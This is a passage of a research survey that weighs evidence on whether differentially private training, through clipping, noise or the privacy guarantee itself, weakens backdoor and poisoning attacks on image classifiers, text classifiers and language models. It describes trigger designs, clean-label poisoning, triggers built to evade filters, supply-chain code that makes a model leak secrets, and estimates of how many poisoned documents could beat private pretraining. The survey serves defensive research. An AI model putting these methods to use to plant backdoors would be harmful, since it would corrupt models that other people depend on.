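In several experiments on images, private training greatly weakened backdoors with a shared trigger, even though there were too many poisoned examples for the privacy guarantee to usefully limit their combined effect. The result depended heavily on how much of a class the attacker poisoned and on training settings such as the learning rate. Most of these experiments used MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attackers who did not try to evade the defence.

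### Poisoning half of one class

Razmi and colleagues compared four kinds of private training on the same attack. They randomly picked a base class and a target class, stamped a 4-by-4-pixel patch in the bottom right corner of half the base class's training images, and gave those images the target label. On CIFAR-10 this poisoned 2,500 of the 50,000 training images.

The CIFAR-10 network was ResNet50, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, with only its final layers retrained. The MNIST network was small and trained from scratch. Neither was trained with data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips), because augmentation weakens attacks by itself. Without any defence, the CIFAR-10 network reached 91.24% accuracy and the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time. The figures for MNIST were 98.92% and 100%.

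With DP-SGD, more noise lowered both accuracy and the success rate. The number of stamped images mattered too. At ε = 1, the attack almost never worked when Razmi and colleagues poisoned 10% of the base class or less, which is at most about 500 images on CIFAR-10. The success rate rose as they poisoned more. (One caption in the paper gives these percentages as shares of the whole training set, but the base class makes up only a tenth of that set, so the larger shares would be impossible.)

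At ε = 1, the defence lowered accuracy by about 10%. A looser privacy budget reduced this loss. With 10% of the base class poisoned, Razmi and colleagues looked for the largest ε that kept the attack success rate at or below 1%. For DP-SGD it was ε = 2, where accuracy was 88.67%, less than three points below the undefended network. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained features, since DP-SGD had to train only a small classifier on top of them.

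Fixed features may also make a small patch harder to learn, but they can't be the only reason the defence worked, because Razmi and colleagues report very similar results on MNIST, where they trained the whole network privately.

Razmi and colleagues also tracked the loss on clean and stamped images during training on CIFAR-10. Without privacy, the loss on stamped images soon fell below the loss on clean ones, as Li and colleagues also found in ordinary training. With DP-SGD at ε = 1, the stamped images had the higher loss, and the network did not readily fit them in the early passes through the data. Razmi and colleagues therefore suggest stopping private training early, before the network starts to fit the poisoned images.

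### PATE

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), another way to achieve differential privacy, divides the private data among many "teacher" networks and trains each on its own part. A final "student" network then trains on separate public images that the teachers label by vote. Each private record affects only one teacher's vote, and random noise in the vote counts hides that effect. The version that Razmi and colleagues tested also discards an image if too few teachers agree on its label.

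The PATE experiment used 200 teachers and treated a fifth of CIFAR-10 as the public images. When half of the base class was poisoned, PATE gave the best combination of accuracy and backdoor resistance of any method tested, but only with the noise switched off, which removes its differential privacy guarantee.

Razmi and colleagues credit the voting. Each teacher trains on 200 of the 40,000 private images, including about ten stamped images and another ten unstamped images of the same class. Ten stamped images are probably too few for a teacher to learn the trigger reliably. The teachers will then often disagree about a stamped public image, and the threshold removes it before the student can learn from it. Two other results fit this explanation. The backdoor's success rate fell when the researchers increased the number of teachers, and it also fell when they raised the threshold, with very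 little loss of accuracy.

Noise in the votes also lowered the success rate, but it gave clean images wrong labels, so accuracy fell sharply. PATE uses some of its privacy budget each time the teachers label an image. With 10,000 images to label, even a high noise setting brought ε down only to 4. The original version of PATE labelled as few as 1,000 images, but Razmi and colleagues did not do this in their main comparison because it would have discarded most of the poisoned images before training, regardless of the noise level.

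PATE's success here is evidence that splitting the data and voting, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, helps against backdoors. It does not show that privacy noise stops them.

### Label privacy

Label differential privacy is a weaker guarantee that protects only the labels. Changing one example's label must barely alter the probability of any outcome of training, but the images themselves get no protection. The simplest method is randomised response, which sometimes replaces a label with another class chosen at random. With ten classes, it keeps the original label with probability

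$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+9},$$

or 23% at ε = 1. Most of the attacker's labels then disappear, but so do most of the correct ones.

Razmi and colleagues tested two methods that lose less accuracy. The first, LP-2ST, trains in two stages. It applies randomised response to part of the data, trains a network on the result, and uses that network to list a few likely classes for each remaining image. The random choice of label for that image is then limited to the list. An image of a cat stamped with the trigger still looks like a cat, so its list probably includes "cat" as well as the attacker's label. Razmi and colleagues suspect that this is why the method often restores the correct label. With half of the base class poisoned, LP-2ST at ε = 1 cut the attack's success rate to 39% and kept accuracy at 78%.

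The second method, ALIBI, adds random noise to every label once, then uses Bayesian inference during training to estimate the original label. Accuracy and attack success fell roughly in proportion as the noise increased.

These are the results for all four methods on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the base class poisoned, at the largest ε that kept the attack success rate to 1% or less:

| Method | Accuracy | ε | Training time |
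|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 88.67% | 2 | 140 seconds |
| PATE | 85.02% | no guarantee | 220 seconds |
| ALIBI | 89.53% | 2 (labels only) | 59 seconds |
| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9 (labels only) | 58 seconds |

PATE no longer did best against this weaker attack. ALIBI was slightly more accurate than DP-SGD and took less than half the time, but their ε values aren't comparable, because ALIBI's guarantee doesn't cover the images.

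The label methods weaken a backdoor by scrambling or correcting the attacker's labels. They do not limit how much the network learns from an image, so their success is not evidence that the backdoor relied on memorisation.

### Did one private network keep only the trigger?

With a noise multiplier of 5.6, Razmi and colleagues varied the clipping norm under RMSProp and under plain stochastic gradient descent with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The two learning rates gave different patterns of attack success. The odd result mentioned earlier came from the lower rate with a small clipping norm. Razmi and colleagues suspect that the network kept the striking, repetitive trigger in this setting but hardly learned ordinary images.

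The conditions make learning difficult. When every gradient reaches the clipping norm, the size of a training step depends on the learning rate multiplied by the clipping norm. If both are small, the network's parameters barely change from their starting values. The network might then learn only patterns that many examples reinforce in the same way, and a repeated patch could well be one of them.

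A poorly trained network may also confuse the base class with the target class whether or not the patch is present, which could inflate the attack success rate. In the extreme case, a network that assigns every image to the target class has 10% accuracy and a 100% attack success rate without having learned anything about the trigger. Testing the same images without the patch would show how much of the apparent success came from the trigger.

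### Finding poison by its loss

If private training stops a network from learning poisoned examples, those examples should still have a high loss when training ends. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, used this to find them. The defender trains a network privately, ranks the training examples by loss, and flags those with the highest loss as possibly poisoned.

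They first tested the idea on outliers that no attacker had designed. They replaced between 0.1% and 10% of MNIST's 60,000 digits with images of letters, then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it. They ranked the images by loss and scored the ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. A score of 100% means that every outlier has a higher loss than every normal image, while a random ranking scores about the same as the share of outliers.

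When letters made up 10% of the data, the ordinary autoencoder scored 72% because it had learned to reconstruct letters too. With a noise multiplier of 10, the score rose to 97%. But when letters made up only 0.1%, the same noise lowered the score from 99.9% to 90%. The ordinary autoencoder had not learned to reconstruct so few letters, and the noise made them harder to tell from digits.

For backdoors, Du and colleagues inverted four pixels in the corner of some MNIST images and relabelled each as the next digit up, one of the attacks in *BadNets*. They poisoned 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the training set and trained a small classifier with a clipping norm of 1. The results for ordinary training and for DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 0.1 were:

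| Poisoned images | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, DP-SGD | Detection score, ordinary | Detection score, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (0.5%) | 47.9% | 0.25% | 73.0% | 92.2% |
| 600 (1%) | 97.1% | 0.28% | 27.0% | 94.9% |
| 3,000 (5%) | 98.1% | 0.39% | 14.9% | 95.3% |

Under ordinary training, detection got worse as the attack got stronger, because the network learned the poisoned images and their loss fell. Under DP-SGD, detection remained good and the attack failed at every level. DP-SGD lowered accuracy on clean test images from about 99% to between 97.3% and 97.7%.

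These results are strong, but a noise multiplier of 0.1 provides no meaningful privacy, because a single example's clipped gradient can be ten times as large as the typical noise in its direction. Clipping without any noise worked about as well, so the results support DP-SGD's training procedure more than differential privacy itself.

Surprisingly, the attack failed with 3,000 poisoned images even though the noise was so weak. It probably failed partly because it spread those images across all ten digits. Each class had about 19 clean images for every poisoned one, and clipping gave the clean majority more influence. In the main experiment by Razmi and colleagues, the base class had only one clean image for each stamped one. The share of a class that is poisoned may therefore predict the outcome better than the total number of poisoned images. The next-digit attack is also harder to learn,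 because the correct response to the trigger depends on the digit.

Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the difference between the average loss on outliers and on normal examples. The bound falls as the number of outliers grows, but ε affects it in two opposite ways. A smaller ε makes the network less sensitive to the outliers, which raises the bound, but the extra noise also keeps the network further from the best possible model, which lowers it. Du and colleagues conclude that ε should be neither too large nor too small. The part of the bound that gets worse as ε grows includes a penalty of

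$$2\sqrt{\frac{n\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta)^2}{2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}},$$

where n is the number of normal training examples and γ is the chance that the bound fails. Losses in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so a penalty above 1 makes the bound useless. With 60,000 examples and γ = 5%, that happens once ε exceeds about 0.0015. The theorem may explain why the best amount of noise varied, but it does not predict the detection scores in these experiments.

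Du and colleagues also report that a pass through the data could take up to 80 times as long in private training as in ordinary training.

### Rare honest images also keep a high loss

The detector flags examples that the network failed to learn, including unusual images with correct labels. Likewise, the theorem of Du and colleagues defines an outlier as any example on which even the best possible model has an unusually high loss, regardless of where the example came from.

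False alarms can easily outnumber poisoned images because most training images are clean. Suppose 300 of 60,000 images are poisoned, and a threshold flags all of them along with 1% of the clean images. About 900 images would be flagged, two-thirds of them clean. Discarding them all would remove the kind of rare example that Feldman argues a network needs to memorise.

MNIST is an easy test for such a detector because networks memorise very little of its ordinary data. On more varied data, private training would probably leave more clean images with a high loss, making them harder to distinguish from poisoned ones.

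The same problem affects the private network's accuracy, even when the network isn't used as a detector. Du and colleagues cite an earlier study in which private models lost much more accuracy on underrepresented classes and subgroups than on the rest of the data, and they say their detector exploits the same phenomenon. If a hospital has few scans of a rare condition, for example, private training could make the network worse at recognising it, for much the same reason that it blocks a small number of poisoned scans.

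Average accuracy can hide this loss. In the experiment with 600 poisoned images, private training lowered average accuracy by 1.25 points. If all of that loss fell on an unusual 2% of the test images, accuracy on them would drop by more than 60 points. Defenders therefore need to check accuracy separately for small classes and groups before they conclude that the defence does little harm.

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) notes from earlier research that poisoning and private training can both reduce accuracy on the same records. Poisoning can then harm a private model more than an ordinary one, even though each record has less influence on the private model. This matters most for attacks that aim to lower accuracy, but an evaluation that reports only a backdoor's success rate would miss it.

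### DP-InstaHide

A defender can also reduce the influence of individual images before training starts. Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) studied this in *DP-InstaHide*, starting with two standard kinds of data augmentation. Mixup averages several images and their labels, so a cat and a truck become a faint double image labelled half "cat" and half "truck". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and weights the two labels by area.

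In their main backdoor experiment, they put a random 4 by 4 patch on CIFAR-10 training images from the target class and left the labels correct. At test time they put the patch on images from another class. The average results over 20 runs were:

| Training | Attack success, 10% of class patched | Attack success, whole class patched | Accuracy, whole class patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.6% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
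| Mixup | 23.9% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

CutMix worked far better than mixup. Borgnia and colleagues explain that CutMix often covers the patch, or pastes in a part of the image without it, so the network has to recognise the target class by other features. Mixup only makes the patch fainter, and when the whole class carries the patch, every mixture that includes the class still contains it.

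None of these backdoor tests involved differential privacy. DP-InstaHide, the private version of the method, averages k images and then adds random Laplace noise of scale σ to each pixel value. For a dataset of n images from which the defender makes T mixtures, the privacy guarantee has δ = 0 and

$$\varepsilon=T\ln\!\left(1+\frac{k}{n}\left(e^{1/(k\sigma)}-1\right)\right)\le\frac{T}{k\sigma}.$$

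Mixing more images together makes each one a smaller part of the average, so the same noise hides it better. But each new mixture uses more of the privacy budget. With 50,000 images, 50,000 mixtures of four images each and a noise scale of 16/255, the theorem gives ε ≈ 210. Doubling the noise still gives ε ≈ 25. Both results assume, as the theorem does, that any two images differ by at most 1 in total over all pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so two images can differ by far more if each value runs from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing the same ε would then require much more noise.

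Borgnia and colleagues tested the noisy version only against gradient matching, an attack that alters training images slightly so that the network misclassifies one chosen test image. Combining noise of scale 16/255 with MaxUp, a method that trains on the hardest of several altered versions of each image, stopped this attack completely. This result doesn't show how DP-InstaHide affects a trigger that works on many images.

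They also report that gradient matching still succeeded 86.25% of the time against DP-SGD. But this is weak evidence about DP-SGD, because their version clipped the gradient of the whole batch instead of each example's gradient. Their network used batch normalisation, which makes each example's output depend on the others in its batch and so rules out ordinary per-example clipping.

### Correct labels and hidden triggers

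Attacks with correct labels are a harder test for some defences because no poisoned image looks mislabelled. In *Sleeper Agent* (2021), the trigger is a patch that appears only at test time. The attacker picks training images from the target class and changes each pixel by at most 16/255, which is difficult to see. The attacker calculates these changes so that training on the altered images pushes the network in the same direction as training on patched images with the target label would.

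With 500 altered images in CIFAR-10, 1% of the training set, the attack succeeded 85.3% of the time. With only 50, the rate was 24.7%. The paper then tested several defences against the stronger version:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 92.2% |
| Mixup | 69.8% | 91.3% |
| Removing images with unusual features (spectral signatures) | 37.2% | 89.9% |
| Clustering images by their features (activation clustering) | 15.2% | 72.4% |
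| DP-SGD | 13.1% | 70.0% |

DP-SGD gave the lowest attack success rate but also the lowest accuracy, and *Sleeper Agent* concludes that this loss of accuracy makes DP-SGD unattractive in practice. Some of the remaining 13% success rate is probably ordinary error. A network that misclassifies 30% of its test images, with errors spread evenly over nine wrong classes, would assign about 3% of images to any particular wrong class even without a trigger.

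Clipping may be especially effective because the attacker deliberately chose images with large gradients. However, the attacker designed the changes on networks trained without privacy. An attacker who expected DP-SGD could choose images with smaller gradients and design the changes on privately trained networks. Jagielski and colleagues designed the poison in their auditing attack, ClipBKD, to account for clipping, and it can have a much more detectable effect than an ordinary patch.

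*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports a similar weakness in attacks with correct labels. Under the defences it tested, which included DP-SGD, success generally fell to about 10%. That is roughly chance, since a tenth of the test images belonged to the target class. It also reports that the attack can withstand these defences if the attacker accounts for them when creating the poison.

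Borgnia and colleagues tested the effect of this preparation on a different defence, mixup with four images. The gradient matching attack succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker ignored the defence and 55% of the time when the attacker designed the poison for it. Razmi and colleagues and Du and colleagues used fixed patches, so their results don't show how DP-SGD would perform against an attacker who had prepared for it.

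### Recent evaluations often omit DP-SGD

Recent comparisons of image defences help little with these questions because several leave out DP-SGD. Abad and colleagues ran 16 defences against five attacks in more than 3,000 experiments but did not test DP-SGD. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) compares its method with five others, none of which is DP-SGD. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) trained networks with DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it calculated robustness certificates and ran no attacks.

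Abad and colleagues found that many defences that worked on MNIST or CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) failed on ImageNet, which is a reason for caution about the earlier experiments. Only one defence tested on ImageNet kept attack success close to zero and accuracy high on every type of network. The others either left the backdoor working or ruined the network's ordinary performance. Training a network from scratch with DP-SGD already reduces accuracy considerably on CIFAR-10, so DP-SGD's results there may be a poor guide to larger datasets.

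Waheed and colleagues tested DP-SGD on text instead of images, using a much larger model with three billion parameters. DP-SGD suppressed a backdoor planted with 67 poisoned records but not one planted with 3,367.

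## Do the results hold for text classifiers and large language models?

Private training also weakens backdoors in text classifiers if the attacker poisons few enough examples. There is much less evidence about models that generate text. Researchers have shown that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor during ordinary pretraining, and Google has pretrained a language model with differential privacy. But nobody seems to have tested this kind of attack on a privately pretrained model.

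### A trigger phrase in text classifiers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, ran what they believed was the first test of this defence on text. They put the phrase "differential privacy" at the start of a few training texts from one class and gave those texts the label of another. Negative film reviews became "positive", for example. They poisoned less than 0.5% of each dataset:

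| Dataset | Task | Training texts | Average length | Poisoned texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 25,000 | 292 words | 100 |
| DBPedia | Topic of encyclopedia entries | 560,000 | 67 words | 500 |
| TREC | Type of question | 5,452 | 11 words | 25 |

They attacked three models on each dataset: a simple one that ignores word order, a small convolutional network, and BERT, a pretrained language model with 109 million parameters. They measured success as the share of test texts that received the attacker's label with the trigger minus the share that received it without the trigger. The subtraction keeps ordinary errors from counting as successes, and it can give slightly negative numbers.

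Clipping without any noise was enough to defeat most of the attacks. These are the results with a clipping norm of 1, which is loose enough to resemble ordinary training, and with a norm of 0.000001:

| Dataset and model | Attack success, norm 1 | Attack success, norm 0.000001 | Accuracy, norm 1 | Accuracy, norm 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, simple | 38.6% | 1.3% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| IMDb, convolutional | 88.2% | 2.7% | 88.1% | 83.9% |
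| IMDb, BERT | 90.7% | 2.9% | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| DBPedia, simple | 90.9% | 0.4% | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| DBPedia, convolutional | 95.0% | 0.1% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| DBPedia, BERT | 75.1% | −0.1% | 95.6% | 99.0% |
| TREC, simple | 98.7% | 12.3% | 86.8% | 68.0% |
| TREC, convolutional | 98.7% | 80.2% | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| TREC, BERT | 100% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 92.8% |

Xu and colleagues also looked for the best clipping or noise setting against each of the nine attacks. They report that in six, attack success fell below 5% and accuracy fell by less than 5 points, though their detailed results show a 5.1-point loss for one of the six, the simple model on IMDb. Their best case is the convolutional network on DBPedia, where attack success fell from 94.9% to 0.8% and accuracy by only half a point. They give the clipping norm for that result as 0.0001, but their detailed results show 98.8% success at 0.0001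 and 0.2% at 0.00001, so one of the two accounts is probably wrong.

Clipping seems to improve BERT's accuracy on DBPedia, most likely because the first run, with 95.6% accuracy, went badly. A fairly loose clipping norm of 0.01 gave 99.4% accuracy, even though the attack still worked 99.5% of the time.

The attacks on TREC were the hardest to stop. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because its questions are so short that the trigger makes up a large part of each one. The share of the class that the attacker poisoned may also matter, as it seemed to for images. If the classes within each dataset are about the same size, the attacker poisoned roughly 3% of one class in TREC, compared with 0.8% in IMDb and 1.3% in DBPedia.

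A well-chosen trigger can also work under stricter clipping. In a second set of attacks, on the two smaller models, Xu and colleagues used a trained model to find three words that already lowered its accuracy when placed before a text. For the simple model on IMDb, all three words were "unfunny". For the convolutional network on DBPedia, this kind of trigger still worked 76.8% of the time at a clipping norm of 0.000001, where the trigger phrase "differential privacy" almost never worked. A norm ten times smaller stopped the attack and left accuracy at 96.8%.

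### Clipping and noise together on BERT

Xu and colleagues then combined clipping and noise on BERT, using settings that had mostly failed on their own:

| Dataset | Clipping norm | Noise multiplier | Attack success, clipping only | Attack success, noise only | Attack success, both | Accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 50.1% | 90.8% | 33.9% | 86.8% |
| DBPedia | 0.001 | 0.005 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 44.5% | 99.2% |
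| TREC | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 95.1% | 80.2% | 30.8% | 87.4% |

The combination helped on all three datasets but still left attack success rates of 31% to 45%. On IMDb and DBPedia, more noise without clipping worked better. Raising the noise multiplier from 0.005 to 0.01 cut the success rate from 90.8% to 4.3% on IMDb and from 99.2% to zero on DBPedia. On TREC, no single setting stopped the attack without greatly reducing accuracy. The strictest clipping still left a 16% success rate, with 62% accuracy.

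These experiments are evidence about limiting gradients more than about privacy. Clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee, and neither does noise alone, because an unclipped gradient can be arbitrarily long. Even with clipping, noise multipliers between 0.005 and 0.1 are far too small for a meaningful privacy guarantee. At 0.005, a single step that includes a given example corresponds to an ε of about 20,000. Xu and colleagues don't report ε, but *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports ε = 1,311 for a multiplier of 0.1 in an experiment on another language model.

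Noise this weak can still disturb training because BERT has so many parameters. At a noise multiplier of 0.005, the noise vector across all 109 million parameters is about 52 times as long as the clipping norm, while the sum of the 32 clipped gradients in a batch is at most 32 times as long. The defence also slowed training. With a clipping norm of 0.000001, the nine models needed an average of 28.7 passes through the data, compared with 8.9 in ordinary training.

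### Private fine-tuning of a larger model

Waheed and colleagues provide the most direct test on a large language model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to classify text from film reviews as positive or negative, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it, so that the model computes with

$$W+BA,$$

where B has r columns and A has r rows. With r = 8, as in this experiment, correcting a 3,000-by-3,000 matrix takes 48,000 trainable numbers instead of nine million. This suits private training because DP-SGD adds noise to every trainable number, so having fewer of them reduces the total noise.

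The trigger was the meaningless string "cf", inserted at a random position. For comparison, Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, a filter that deletes words that are improbable in their context. The average attack success rates over five runs were:

| Poisoned records, out of 67,349 | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 7.9% |
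| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 8.3% |

Accuracy was 95.8% with neither poison nor a defence, about 94% at ε = 8, and between 88% and 90% at ε = 1. Tightening the budget lowered accuracy by several points and added little protection. With 673 poisoned records, the difference between 54.7% and 50.2% is within the variation between runs.

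Waheed and colleagues attribute this pattern to group privacy, whose protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. This explains the direction of the pattern but not the numbers. If a clean model gives the attacker's label 1% of the time, group privacy sets no useful limit beyond four records at ε = 1, or for even one record at ε = 8. Private training nevertheless withstood 67 records at both budgets. The results fit better with their other suggestion, that thousands of poisoned records push the model in a shared direction, which limits on individual records don't prevent.

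ONION was much better against large numbers of poisoned records, because it deletes the trigger no matter how often the model has seen it. But it only works if the trigger looks out of place. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), the attackers designed triggers to get past ONION and still succeeded 99.89% of the time.

That attack targets models that generate text, whereas Waheed and colleagues used their model only as a classifier. Malicious code supplied with a model makes it memorise secrets, such as access keys, from the private data during fine-tuning, so that the attacker can later retrieve them with special queries. Without a defence, the attacker recovered more than 98% of the secrets. DP-SGD at ε = 4 reduced this to zero, but removed over half of the improvement from fine-tuning on some tasks. The attack requires the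 model to memorise individual items, so the result agrees with the experiments on trigger sets and *The Secret Sharer*. However, the malicious code could detect DP-SGD and switch it off.

### 250 poisoned documents

Large language models are pretrained on enormous collections of text that include public web pages. A study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that whether an attacker can poison a model depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of this text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share, which would be impractical for the largest models.

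In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). This was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose by more than 50.

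With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters to obey harmful requests that included a trigger.

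Anthropic cautions that the result may not extend to larger models or to more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The result also comes from ordinary training, so it doesn't show how many documents an attacker would need to backdoor a model trained with DP-SGD.

Like the attacks, the privacy guarantee depends on the number of poisoned records and not on their share of the data. Suppose each poisoned document counts as one record, and a clean model has a 1% chance of the attacker's outcome. Group privacy keeps the upper limit below 100% only if

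$$e^{250\varepsilon}\times 0.01<1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon<\frac{\ln 100}{250}\approx 0.018 .$$

A larger dataset doesn't relax this requirement, although it can reduce the accuracy lost at a small ε. The simple model of push against noise gives a similar prediction, because its ratio for one poisoned example depends mainly on the privacy budget. Private pretraining might therefore raise the number of documents an attacker needs without making that number grow with the dataset.

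### What VaultGemma guarantees

Google's VaultGemma has a privacy budget about 100 times as large as that limit. It has one billion parameters, and at its release in September 2025 it was the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a training outcome has a 1% chance without poisoned data, adding one poisoned sequence can raise that chance to at most 7.4%, and adding two can raise it to at most 55%. With three, the calculated bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the chance.

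The guarantee compares training with and without a single sequence, but an attacker controls whole documents. Google's software cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Removing a document that spans three sequences therefore means removing three records. The document as a whole is protected only at ε = 6, which allows a probability to rise by a factor of about 400. Google also included some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately, so a document that spans two sequences and appears seven times amounts to 14 records.

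The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so a typical one wouldn't fit into a single VaultGemma sequence. If each of the 250 documents were split into two records, the largest useful ε would fall from 0.018 to about 0.009. Splitting might not help this attack, though, because each document contained the trigger only once, and a piece with gibberish but no trigger doesn't teach the model to connect the two.

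But Anthropic points out that an attacker who could get one poisoned web page into the training data could easily repeat the trigger by making the page longer. A single document of 256,000 tokens, with the trigger and some gibberish in every stretch of 1,024 tokens, would make up 250 records.

Protecting each user's data as a whole would close this loophole, because one person's oversized page would then count as a single record. Sinha and McKenna (2025) say in the blog post announcing VaultGemma that this approach is better when developers can tell which data belong to whom. However, an attacker could still publish under many names, and it is often unclear who wrote text collected from the web.

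### Memorisation and lost ability

To test for memorisation, Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with a difference of up to 10%. Earlier Gemma models all reproduced some of their training text, but VaultGemma produced no detectable matches.

The result suggests that VaultGemma would also resist a backdoor that depends on one memorised passage. It is much weaker evidence that the model would resist a backdoor whose trigger is shared across documents. A model with the backdoor of Souly and colleagues could write new gibberish each time without copying any training document, and would then pass Google's test.

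Differential privacy also made the model considerably less capable. The scores on three standard tests, in per cent, were:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

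Sinha and McKenna describe VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is largest on the test that depends most on knowing particular facts. This fits Feldman's argument that models need to memorise to learn rare things, though the two models also differ in their training data and methods.

Ramesh and colleagues found a similar loss when they asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was released before those articles existed.

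They also tested how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it. They invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without noise, the pretrained version could recall facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times per pass.

Like the planted number in *The Secret Sharer*, an invented fact resembles an item in a trigger set. At ε = 13, the group privacy guarantee does not rule out a model learning an item with 60 copies, so private training again suppressed more memorisation than the guarantee requires. However, the invented facts together made up only 580 statements per pass, and private training works poorly on small datasets. Sixty copies might have a different effect in a large dataset.

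### Would 250 documents work against private pretraining?

The VaultGemma report includes no backdoor test, and Waheed and colleagues say that none of the earlier DP-SGD studies they cite reports a backdoor on a large language model. VaultGemma's published settings do allow a rough estimate of how the push from poisoned sequences compares with the noise. Its dataset of 13 trillion tokens makes about 12.7 billion sequences, and training used 100,000 batches of about 518,000 sequences, so each sequence appeared about four times. With a noise multiplier of 0.61, the simple model gives a push-to-noise ratio of about 0.02 for one poisoned sequence and about 5 for 250 poisoned sequences that all push in the same direction.

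Razmi and colleagues saw an image backdoor fail at a ratio of about 64, so 250 sequences could well be too few. But learning to write gibberish after a rare phrase may be easier than learning a small patch in the corner of an image, and the model doesn't learn a different response to that phrase from the clean text. The estimate is too crude to show whether 250 sequences would be enough.

A proper test would pretrain matching models with and without DP-SGD, vary the number of poisoned documents, and measure the attack on new prompts. It should also check whether the backdoor survives later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has a suitable design, with models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and measurements after pretraining and after each of three later stages. The computing power required is an obstacle, since private pretraining needs very large batches. Google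 used 2,048 specialised chips to train a single model of one billion parameters.

### Backdoors that private fine-tuning doesn't cover

Many developers fine-tune a model that someone else pretrained, and the privacy guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor already in that model. Ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove such a backdoor. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), backdoors planted in the weights of BERT and similar models typically still worked almost 100% of the time after fine-tuning with LoRA.

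Private fine-tuning probably wouldn't do much to weaken a backdoor that a model learned in pretraining. Ramesh and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on facts learned in ordinary pretraining. A backdoor might be just as durable, although they didn't test one.

An attacker may also control part of the training process. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies a language model that several clients train together through a central server. The server planted the backdoor, which worked 95% to 100% of the time even when the clients clipped their updates and added noise. Clipping and noise limit how much the clients' data can affect the model, but they do not restrict the server.

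## Is it the clipping, the noise or the privacy that stops the attack?

Clipping seems to provide much of the protection when an attacker has only one or a few poisoned examples. It does less against many copies of a poisoned example. Noise can help in that case, but it often ruins the model's ordinary performance. The privacy guarantee explains little of what researchers have measured, because attacks often fail at privacy budgets far too large for the guarantee to rule them out. But no experiment has yet separated all three causes for a backdoor in a deep network.

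### Competing explanations

DP-SGD adds clipping, noise and a privacy guarantee that depends on both, so an experiment that compares it with ordinary training changes all three at once.

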